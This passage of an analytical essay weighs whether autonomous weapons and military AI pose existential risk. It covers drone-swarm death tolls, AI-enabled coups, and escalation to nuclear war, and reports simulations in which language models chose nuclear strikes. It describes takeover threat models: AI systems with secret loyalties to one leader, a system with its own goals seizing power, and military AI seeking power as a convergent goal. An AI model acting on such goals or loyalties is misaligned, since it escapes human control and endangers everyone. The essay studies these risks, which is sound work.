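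Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, has made the best-known comparison between swarms and nuclear weapons. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, published by the Modern War Institute, he argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction. He defines these as groups of drones that move by themselves, choose their own targets and collaborate. In a separate article, he writes that a swarm is unlikely to match most nuclear weapons but could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with tens of thousands of deaths. Maas and colleagues give tolls of at least 140,000 for Hiroshima, which is above that range, and 74,000 for Nagasaki.

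Could a swarm really do this to a city? The most detailed sceptical answer came from Kyle Bogosian, who had earlier defended autonomous weapons in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and who debated with Aguirre under his post. Bogosian's objections were mostly practical:

- **Range.** Drones that cost $100 could fly only about 100 metres. Consumer models that could manage several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a weapon has to carry more than a toy does.
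- **Shelter.** Most people are in a building or a vehicle at any given moment. An attack spreading out from one place would take perhaps half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres, and by then everyone with a phone would know about it.
- **Defence.** People who feared such attacks would prepare for them, as civilians under bombardment do, and cities could install defences no more complicated than the attacking drones.

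Bogosian added that building hundreds of thousands of killing machines would be a considerable industrial project, beyond any terrorist group.

Aguirre replied that this was speculative, assumed that the attackers' technology would not improve, and required expensive protection for every soft target. Bogosian answered that if we imagine the attackers improving, we should imagine the defenders improving too. That is fair, but defenders have the harder job because they have to protect every city an attacker might choose. Choussat similarly argues that the available defences can work locally but will struggle to cover a whole urban area.

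Bogosian's objections are strongest against the $100 price, because a drone that can fly several kilometres, find people and get past defences will cost more than that. They are weaker against the idea that a state could kill 100,000 people with such drones if it spent ten or twenty times as much as Aguirre supposed.

A state that could build such weapons might not want to. Readers of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a version of Choussat's article posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that anyone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately already has cheaper ways to do it. Several doubted that terrorists could run such a complicated programme without the intelligence services noticing. One thought the most likely buyers were weak states that wanted a deterrent. Choussat also thinks the weapons would be more useful to rogue states than to superpowers, which have other ways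 to threaten a city.

### From a hundred thousand deaths to a million

An attack as deadly as the Hiroshima bombing would be an appalling crime, but 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the threshold that Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe. Citing cost and supply, they doubted that swarms would soon reach it.

Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They thought states that already had nuclear weapons would probably see swarms as an addition to them. They cited a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a publisher of defence information, that worldwide purchases over the following decade would total about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones. The civilian market was much larger, at around 5 million consumer drones in 2020, with 9.6 million expected in 2030. They acknowledged that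 attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if all of that commercial capacity went into weapons, but thought the small size of the military market showed that this was still far off.

The supply figures are out of date. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 alone, more than 2,000 times as many as Jane's had expected the entire world to buy in ten years, though Jane's was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. China makes most of the world's consumer drones and many of the parts in both armies' drones, so it could probably outproduce either country if it chose to. The Ukrainian and Russian figures are government plans and claims, and could be far off, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the argument from supply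 to hold.

By Aguirre's rule of two drones per death, 4.5 million drones would be enough to kill more than 2 million people. Drones have killed far fewer than that in the war, even though Choussat attributes 80% of its casualties to them. Many drones never reach their targets, many are meant for vehicles or buildings, and soldiers hide. The war is therefore good evidence that industry can supply drones in these numbers, but it is also evidence against assuming that half of them will each kill someone.

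More importantly, most of these drones have human pilots, though software sometimes takes over for the last part of the flight. Choussat explains that telling friend from foe on a battlefield, among decoys and camouflage, still takes a person. An army with a million drones therefore still needs a great many pilots. Mass production has come before the danger Jones and Aguirre feared, which was that one person could command such a force without needing many others to carry out the order.

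This may not last long, because jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build drones that need no radio link. It also matters less for massacres than for battles. A commander who doesn't care whom the drones kill doesn't need them to tell friend from foe, and Choussat expects indiscriminate weapons to be easier to make for that reason. If so, a large state at war could realistically kill a million people with autonomous weapons, and Maas and colleagues' reassurance relied too heavily on a market that was about to change.

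### From a million deaths to everyone

Turchin, a Russian researcher on global risks, tried to work out what human extinction by drone would take. He started with a deliberately oversimplified model in which every drone works perfectly, kills one person, and is already where it needs to be. He left out defences and motive. For a world population of about 10 billion, at $30 per drone, the price of the cheapest small camera drone he could find on sale, the drones would cost $300 billion.

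Turchin considered this beyond the reach of both terrorists and superpowers, especially as delivery would cost more than the drones. But the population figure was too high. Using the 2018 population of about 7.6 billion lowers the total to about $230 billion, roughly a third of what the United States then spent on its armed forces each year. Turchin suggested that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone for 10 billion targets. He thought mass production might lower the price to little more than $1 per drone.

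He then turned each of the usual objections into a condition that would have to hold before drone swarms could threaten humanity as a whole. The table compares these conditions with the situation in 2026.

| Turchin's condition | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1 | Small attack drones in Ukraine cost about $500 |
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, effective robotic brains | Less likely than it looked in 2018 |
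| Drones can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps on larger carriers | Small drones fly for minutes, though carriers exist |
| Drones outnumber their targets and get through defences | Armies stop a large share of them, while most cities have little protection |
| Arms races, war, hacking or mistaken commands lead to mass use against civilians | Mass production has begun, mainly for use against armies |

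Turchin put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1%. He did not derive this figure from the model or say what period it covers, so it is best read as a judgment that such an extinction is very unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a wider disaster, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

Turchin's condition about superintelligence, by which he meant AI well beyond human ability, has become the least plausible. His scenario needs several years in which narrow AI is good enough to fly billions of killer drones but nothing much smarter exists. General-purpose models have since improved very quickly, while drones still cost far more than $1. If that continues, AI with far broader abilities will arrive before the billions of drones do, and the main question will be what that AI does, including with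 any robotic forces that already exist. Very capable AI might also run the factories that make drones cheap, but a world with such factories would face greater dangers than drones.

Aguirre's $400 includes failures and delivery, so it is a better starting point than Turchin's $30. Multiplied by today's population of about 8.3 billion, it gives $3.3 trillion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world's military spending in 2024 at about $2.7 trillion. On paper, then, killing everyone would cost about as much as the world's armed forces spend in 15 months, or an eighth of their budgets over a decade.

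This is alarmingly affordable, but production is a greater obstacle than money. At two drones per person, the attacker would need 16.6 billion of them. Buying that many at the rate Ukraine planned for 2025 would take about 3,700 years. An industry as large as the one that makes smartphones, which ships about 1.2 billion a year, would need 14 years, and other countries would presumably notice and respond in that time.

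The $400 figure also can't stay constant, because the first victims of an attack are in crowded places and have had no warning. Survivors then go indoors, leave the city, or start shooting at drones. Turchin allowed for hundreds of drones to kill each person on a warship or in a bunker. He thought basements would protect most people for only a few days, but submarines could keep their crews out of reach for six months or more, and drones might never reach the most remote islands.

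If an attack killed all but 10,000 people, scattered evenly over the 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, each survivor would have 13,500 square kilometres to hide in, an area larger than Jamaica. A cheap drone that flies 2 kilometres and can see 50 metres to either side searches a fifth of a square kilometre, so finding one person would take about 67,500 drones. At $200 each, including delivery, they would cost $13.5 million, compared with $400 for each of the first victims.

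Even so, a single search of all that land would add only $135 billion to the $3.3 trillion. But one search would miss everyone in a house, a cave, a forest or a boat, and people would move around afterwards, so the attacker would have to keep searching for years. Somebody would have to keep making drones during that time, and the attacker would already have killed nearly everyone who knows how. RAND's requirement that an AI bent on extinction be able to survive without human maintainers also applies to a human with the same aim.

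A pathogen doesn't have this problem because it copies itself in its victims, whereas every further death by drone needs another drone that somebody has built and delivered. Choussat mentions that one attraction of swarms is that an attacker could besiege a city and keep the destruction inside it. This may well make the weapons more tempting to use, but it makes them much less capable of causing extinction. Aguirre himself, replying to a reader of his post, guessed that unless autonomous weapons could replicate, the risk of global catastrophe from them would come mainly through escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term.

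Hardly anybody wants to kill everyone. A state at war might want to destroy an enemy population, but it would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places uninvolved in the war, let alone attack its own citizens. Turchin's route to extinction requires an enormous stockpile of weapons, built for another purpose, to receive an accidental order to attack all humans. This is conceivable, but each step is unlikely.

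### Armed forces that cannot refuse

Many people have wanted to rule, however, and weapons that never disobey would help them. Maas and colleagues argued that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but listed mass internal repression and genocide among the scenarios that needed more research. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so autonomous weapons could help cause one without billions of drones or millions of deaths.

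The fullest account of how someone might use AI to stage a coup is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the government. Davidson, the lead author, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) that a coup takes hold when people see the armed forces going along with it. A plotter therefore doesn't need every soldier's support, but does need each soldier to believe that the others won't resist.

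Soldiers have sometimes checked their leaders by refusing orders. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev sent troops into the city, but elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. This check failed in Beijing in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government removed him and found other officers who would.

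With autonomous forces, the plotter would have to persuade far fewer people. The weapons would check that an order carried the right authorisation and then act, without waiting to see what other units did or assessing whether the order was legal. There may still be technicians who could sabotage the system, but they would be fewer than an army's soldiers and would not have to face the people in the square.

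Aguirre sees a dilemma in designing weapons to refuse illegal orders. A weapon that can reject its user's commands might reject the wrong ones, and people could find it hard to correct or switch off. But if it can't reject commands, it removes an existing barrier to atrocities. People who rely on the fixed-task argument want the obedient kind of weapon, which is also the kind someone planning a coup would want.

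However, *AI-enabled coups* is mostly about more advanced technology than this, namely AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, military strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They describe three sources of danger. AI systems could replace human staff and be loyal to one leader, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everybody, and a small group could have sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

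Narrow weapons can do only part of this. A swarm of drones could clear protesters from a square or kill a rival's bodyguards, but it couldn't collect taxes, run a railway or find out who is printing opposition leaflets. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. A general strike shut down the city, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up within days, although nobody had defeated his troops in battle. The strike would have worked just as well against drones, at least until they began killing strikers, and a government can't kill too many of the people who keep its power stations running. To rule without these people's cooperation, a ruler would also need AI that could do the civil servants' and engineers' jobs.

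Even a successful coup would be far from an existential catastrophe. To become one, the resulting regime would have to last indefinitely and control the whole world, including several countries with nuclear weapons. Past tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, the elite split, another country invaded, or the security forces lost faith. Autonomous forces would mostly protect a ruler against disloyalty in the security forces. They might also make a split in the elite less likely, since a ruler who needs fewer generals has fewer potential rivals. They would not stop a ruler from dying of old age, although a regime might pass control of the weapons to a chosen successor.

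One reader of Aguirre's post suspected that the odds of lasting global totalitarianism were in the same general range as those of other existential catastrophes. The reader thought that if autonomous weapons made autocracies less dependent on popular support, that might be among the weapons' most troubling effects. There is very little evidence for checking such odds. Before anyone had built an army of drones, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but this was an educated guess.

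The argument about tyranny also partly conflicts with the argument about terrorists. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark warned that autonomous weapons would shift power away from states. If they were right, rebels could use the same cheap drones against a dictator, and Ukraine has shown how much damage a weaker side can do with them. But a government that controls the factories, imports and airspace has large advantages over domestic rebels that Russia never had over Ukraine. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the decisive weapon is one that people can assemble in a garage or a coordinated force that only a state can build.

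Some critics of the coup scenario have asked whether rule by a small group of people would be as bad as rule by an AI, since a human dictator would share at least some of our values and might relent or have kinder heirs. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant replied that the two dangers are hard to separate. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to monitor it, so the attempt would make it easier for a system with its own goals to take power for itself. The would-be dictator therefore depends on the fixed-task argument being true, and it is less likely to be true of the capable systems needed for a lasting seizure of power than of a drone that can only find a radar.

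## The case that autonomous weapons make catastrophic war more likely

Autonomous weapons could also be a risk factor for an existential catastrophe, by making a nuclear war more likely. No tyrant or terrorist has to want that war. Aguirre thinks accidental escalation is probably the most worrying way in which an arms race in these weapons would destabilise the world. (Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or scope, whether or not anyone intended it.)

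### Fewer soldiers at risk

A government that starts a war usually faces a political backlash when its soldiers die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that using machines reduces this backlash and so makes wars more frequent. They deliberately make their case harder to prove by assuming that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than ordinary forces do.

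Even so, they expect governments to find it easier to attack much weaker countries, because few of the attacker's own people would die. The weaker side could no longer deter an invasion by threatening to kill soldiers, so it might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between evenly matched powers, they expect more small clashes, any of which could escalate. Improving the weapons would weaken many objections to them but strengthen this one, because a more capable machine can replace more soldiers.

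Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, finds this logic "a little bit gross" because it treats soldiers' deaths as a useful restraint on politicians, and would equally justify banning body armour and medics. He also points out that robot armies cost money, so governments have a reason not to lose them. He calculates that, assuming half of war deaths are civilian, robots would increase total deaths only if governments regarded the difference between losing a human army and losing a comparable robot one as more than a third of the total cost of war.

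Bogosian thought this could go either way, with worse results in foreign interventions than in wars of national security. The condition may well hold for interventions. In October 1993, a battle in Mogadishu killed 18 American soldiers, and within days the United States decided to leave Somalia. The loss of 18 robots would have been very unlikely to have the same effect.

His other objection is that a remotely piloted vehicle protects soldiers just as well as an autonomous one. He is right, so a ban on autonomy would leave much of the problem in place. But autonomy adds scale, since a remotely piloted force can't grow beyond its supply of pilots.

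### Faster than people can intervene

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. A commenter on Bogosian's essay imagined a military equivalent, in which Chinese and American weapons start an all-out war over some mistake and stop just as suddenly, with 100 million people dead. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls such wars "flash wars". CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to control. Commanders might hand decisions to machines because their rivals had, and then no longer be able to manage escalation or easily end the war.

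Suppose two rival states each keep armed drones over a disputed area of sea, programmed to fire on anything that fires at them. One drone mistakes a fishing boat's flare for a missile launch and shoots at the boat, and a stray round hits a drone from the other side. Nearby drones on that side return fire, and every drone in range joins in. Forty drones are shot down before an officer on either side has read the first alert. Soldiers at a border post might have taken cover and radioed for orders, giving someone a chance to stop the fight.

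Bogosian replied to the commenter that an all-out war of this kind would require automation up to the command of whole theatres, which he didn't expect soon. He added that armies can set machines to a defensive posture, as they already do with crewed units. This is a good objection, and the fixed-task argument supports it because the forty drones have neither the authority nor the means to bomb a city, so people would have to turn the skirmish into a war.

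But those people would be deciding after losing a fleet in seconds, with no idea what the other side would do next. A battle also has no neutral operator who can pause it. In the 2010 stock market crash, a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

### Predictable to the owner but not to the enemy

An army wants to know exactly what its weapon will do, but an enemy who can also predict the weapon can exploit it. If a radar-hunting drone always dives on the strongest matching signal, the enemy can put a strong transmitter in an empty field and let the drones destroy that. Aguirre argues that when autonomous weapons are built to fight one another, their designers will therefore want simple rules that keep the weapon predictable to its owner, but also enough flexibility and improvisation to keep the enemy from exploiting it.

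He expects competition to favour flexibility and speed, so that the weapons react to each other in ways nobody can foresee or interrupt. Even the ability to stop could become a handicap, because a drone that waits three seconds for a person to veto its attack will probably lose to one that doesn't.

The conflict is less severe for targets than for tactics. A designer can randomise a drone's route and the timing of its dive while keeping a strict list of what it may attack, so its owner could predict what it would hit but not how it would get there. But the enemy will study the list and disguise its radars so that they don't match it, which gives the designer a reason to replace the list with looser criteria. This pressure on the fixed task will be strongest in a long war between capable opponents.

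### Incidents that are hard to read

If a drone crosses a border and destroys a radar, the victim has no pilot to capture and question, and has to work out whether the other government ordered the attack, an officer exceeded his orders, the software failed, or somebody else sent the drone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can interpret military errors as deliberate acts, and that a conflict can escalate through the interaction of automated systems, human decisions and missing information without any AI deciding to start it.

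A 2023 publication from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that its rival will see the act as escalation. The stray round over the sea would be an accident. Moving a hundred armed drones up to a border as a precaution might lead to inadvertent escalation.

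Aguirre also expects the weapons to be harder to trace, which would tempt states to use them. In reply, Bogosian asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks. It also seemed odd to him that the weapons would be safe enough to tempt their users yet likely to cause dangerous escalation, since a victim who doesn't know whom to blame can't retaliate at once.

The second puzzle is easy to answer, because an attacker can mistakenly expect to escape blame. The first is harder to dismiss. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plant at Abqaiq. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, the United States blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. Neither the Americans nor the Saudis bombed Iran in response. Uncertainty about who was responsible can't have been the only reason, but it gave both governments an excuse to wait. That excuse would be less useful to leaders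 who believed they had only minutes to act.

### How the danger could reach nuclear weapons

Few of these incidents would approach a global catastrophe unless they involved nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. They focus on nuclear command and control, which covers warning systems, communication links, weapon systems, and the people who order nuclear strikes, carry them out or prevent unauthorised ones. The table's last column separates the risks of autonomous weapons from those of military AI in general.

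| Pathway | How it could lead to nuclear war | Part played by autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | AI authorises a launch, or chooses the targets after a launch order, without human supervision | None |
| Pressure on people | Faster conflict leaves leaders less time, or they overestimate the enemy's AI | Indirect: fast weapons speed up the crisis |
| Peripheral systems | AI fails in a power grid or an intelligence system that nuclear forces rely on | Small |
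| Information | False or confusing information misleads leaders about an attack | None |
| Cyberattack | Hackers use AI to disrupt command systems | None |
| Strategic stability | Machines find or threaten the other side's nuclear forces | Direct |

Any of these could end in a deliberate first strike, a launch based on false information, or a launch nobody properly decided on. Maas and colleagues also describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party tricks two nuclear states into fighting each other.

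Automated launch is the most frightening pathway, but few governments seem to want it. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's missiles more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators were still involved. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have since said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

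Autonomous weapons matter most for their effect on strategic stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, which is why states hide missiles in submarines. Suppose cheap underwater drones became good enough to follow every one of a country's missile submarines. The drones' task would be fixed ("find this submarine and stay close"), and they might never fire a shot. But the country could no longer be sure that its deterrent would survive, and in a crisis it might use its weapons before it lost them. Maas and colleagues note that the mere presence of such machines near nuclear forces could look like preparation for a first strike.

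*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could themselves destroy command centres and nuclear weapons very quickly. As this becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume it might lose its arsenal.

An attack somewhat like this happened in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on lorries and attacked several air bases, destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Human pilots steered the drones, reportedly with some help from software. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to part of a nuclear force does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But bombers are the part that Russia needs least, and an attack on its missile submarines would carry a much greater risk of nuclear war.

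However, a RAND research brief for the US Air Force concludes that individual technologies typically enable a failure of deterrence but do not cause it, and that small improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive. The risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate an existing source of conflict. Drones that track submarines would therefore be most dangerous in combination with, say, accurate missiles and a territorial dispute.

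Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe is a separate dispute, but a large one would almost certainly be a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an American war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and ruin harvests. By one estimate, a war with about 100 bombs could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20–40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation.

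Some scientists dispute these climate models, and some analysts expect humanity to survive even if more than 99.99% of people died. Others reply that the survivors might die out gradually, or rebuild a society with far worse prospects. People would probably recover from most nuclear wars, but nobody has observed one, and even a modest chance of permanent ruin would make nuclear war an existential risk.

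### The expected-value argument

Defenders of autonomous weapons often say the weapons save soldiers' lives. Aguirre accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how large a rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the lives saved.

Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves *n* lives in conventional wars. A nuclear war would kill *N* people, and the machines change its probability from *p* to *p′*. The expected number of extra deaths from nuclear war is (*p′* − *p*)*N*, so the exchange is a bad one when

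(*p′* − *p*)*N* > *n*

Aguirre estimates that a nuclear war between major powers would kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year, and cites estimates of roughly 0.5% to 20% for the probability of such a war over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 (0.5% × 10% × 1 billion) and about 140 million (20% × 10% × 7 billion). Aguirre rounds the upper figure to 150 million. He thinks that saving soldiers' lives could never make up for this increase.

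Bogosian tried to estimate *n*. He took a figure of 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states, supposed that automation would prevent a quarter of them, and added up the savings over three decades:

87,000 × 0.25 × 30 ≈ 650,000 lives

He conceded that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought 10% was too pessimistic. He also argued that the most likely values are towards the lower end of Aguirre's range.

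However, the rise can be far smaller than 10%. If *p* is 5% and *N* is 3 billion, the expected death toll from nuclear war is 150 million, and 650,000 is only about 0.4% of that. Autonomous weapons would therefore offset all the lives saved in Bogosian's estimate if they raised the probability of nuclear war from 5% to about 5.02%. Wars have become deadlier since he wrote, but doubling his death toll would only raise the break-even point to 5.04%.

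Aguirre's conclusion fails at the bottom of his ranges. With a 0.5% probability and 1 billion deaths, the risk would have to rise by 13% of its value to cancel out the 650,000 lives saved, so with a 10% rise autonomous weapons would still save lives on balance. At the top of the ranges, a rise of 0.05% would be enough to cancel them out.

By the same arithmetic, if autonomous weapons lowered the probability of nuclear war from 5% to 4.98%, they would save another 650,000 lives in expectation, as many as they save on the battlefield. Their expected effect on the number of deaths then depends almost entirely on whether they raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Bogosian came close to saying this when he wrote that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects.

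He also gave a reason why the weapons might lower it. In his earlier essay he argued that a clash between machines carries less "political sting" than one that kills people, because a country can pay compensation for lost equipment. Autonomous weapons might therefore cause more clashes and still make a major war less likely.

Suppose that crewed patrols would produce ten clashes over some period, each with a 1% chance of growing into a major war, for a total risk of about 10%. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance per clash to 0.25%, the total risk falls to about 7%. If they cut the chance per clash only to 0.5%, the total risk rises to about 14%. Simmons-Edler and colleagues focus mainly on the number of clashes, and Bogosian on what happens after each one.

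### Wargames with human players

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) tested the worry about speed in a RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players handled a future crisis between countries with large numbers of autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their forces to more or less autonomous settings to signal resolve, and an opponent could easily misread these signals.

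This shows that the mechanism is plausible, but a single game can't show how often it would happen or whether the same players would have escalated as far with crewed ships and aircraft. Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg did make that kind of comparison in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down an aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. He then checked the results with a survey experiment. According to a Boston University Pardee School report on a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

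The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts a similar real case. On June 20, 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that killing some 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

In his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent, because leaders use them where they would not risk a crew, but make each conflict less likely to escalate. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his description of drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government can send a drone, or shoot one down, when it would otherwise have to either do nothing or kill someone.

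This is the best evidence that the risk could go down, but it covers a narrow situation. The aircraft in the games had remote pilots, so they could not test what happens when machines react to each other in seconds. The games also covered only the loss of a single machine. Restraint seems to depend on nobody dying, and drones that kill people don't produce it. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and within a week the United States had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

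There is also no reason to expect the same restraint when machines threaten nuclear forces. A country that finds a drone following its missile submarine will worry about the submarine, whatever happens to the drone. Autonomous weapons may therefore lower the risk of a major war when they replace crewed patrols, and raise it when they make an opponent's nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy.

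### Language models in simulated crises

More evidence comes from experiments in which large language models play national leaders or advise them. The models are not autonomous weapons, but they may influence the people who decide whether to escalate, and the experiments test how software behaves when it has to judge an opponent's intentions.

In an influential early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. Their options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear ones were rare. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with human experts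 in a non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer simulation. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model's side was told it was an accident.

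At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent backed down 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war. This fits the worry about accidents, but Payne wrote the rule that caused them, so the games don't show how often real accidents would happen.

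Deadlines had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne points out that a model can look safe in one test and become dangerous when the same kind of crisis has a time limit. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the change.

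Later experiments produced very different numbers. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers to the escalation questions, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that their leaders expected to win, then asked them for the last move in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Five launched in nearly every condition.

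GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare them directly.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a realistic crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the final move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

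The rates are not strictly comparable, since a game with more turns gives a model more chances to use a weapon. Even so, the same model's range, from under 2% to 100%, mostly reflects how the tests were designed.

A model's answers can also vary within a single test. Touchent found that in an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the prompt was in English and 17% when it was in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked such a model for advice twice would sometimes get different answers.

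None of these studies shows that AI would make a real nuclear war more likely. The simulations put no lives at risk, no officials challenged the models' decisions, and some of the rules rewarded victory above everything. Payne calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial". Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models were more warlike than people. History doesn't provide a baseline either, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war.

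Wargames with human players have some of the same weaknesses. No simulation could settle the expected-value argument if the effect were small. To detect a rise in the risk of nuclear war from 5% to 5.02% by ordinary statistical standards, researchers would need about 16 million games with autonomous weapons and another 16 million without them.

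## The case that the argument fails as weapons become more general

A munition that can only match radar pulses can't turn on its makers, as the fixed-task argument holds, but the fixed task may not be the reason. The word "narrow" covers several limits, and engineers can remove some of them without changing the task.

### Four ways to be narrow

A weapon can be narrow in any of these respects:

- **Task:** what people have assigned it to do, such as destroying the radars in one valley.
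- **Competence:** what it can work out. The basic munition can compare pulses with a list, and that is all.
- **Means:** what it can act on. The munition controls its own flight and one warhead.
- **Reach:** how far its effects extend in space and time. For the munition, this is one valley for a few hours.

Today's munitions are narrow in all four, so we can't tell which limit accounts for their good record. Other machines help separate them. The Soviet Perimeter system had a narrow task and very little competence, but its means were a superpower's nuclear missiles, and it could have killed hundreds of millions of people while working as designed. The computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya had enormous reach. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that each was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could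 not adapt, yet in 2017 they spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage.

A broad task can also be harmless. If someone told the basic munition to win the war, it would go on comparing pulses.

Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate probably deserve more credit than they get. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI whose goals have no bounds in space or time has a reason to seek military power, because anyone else with power might eventually get in its way. A drone with two hours to search one valley has little use for power that would take a year to accumulate. But a target profile alone does not set such limits. An order to "destroy every radar of this type", with no area or expiry date, specifies the target precisely but allows the fighting to continue indefinitely.

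### How a fixed goal produces other goals

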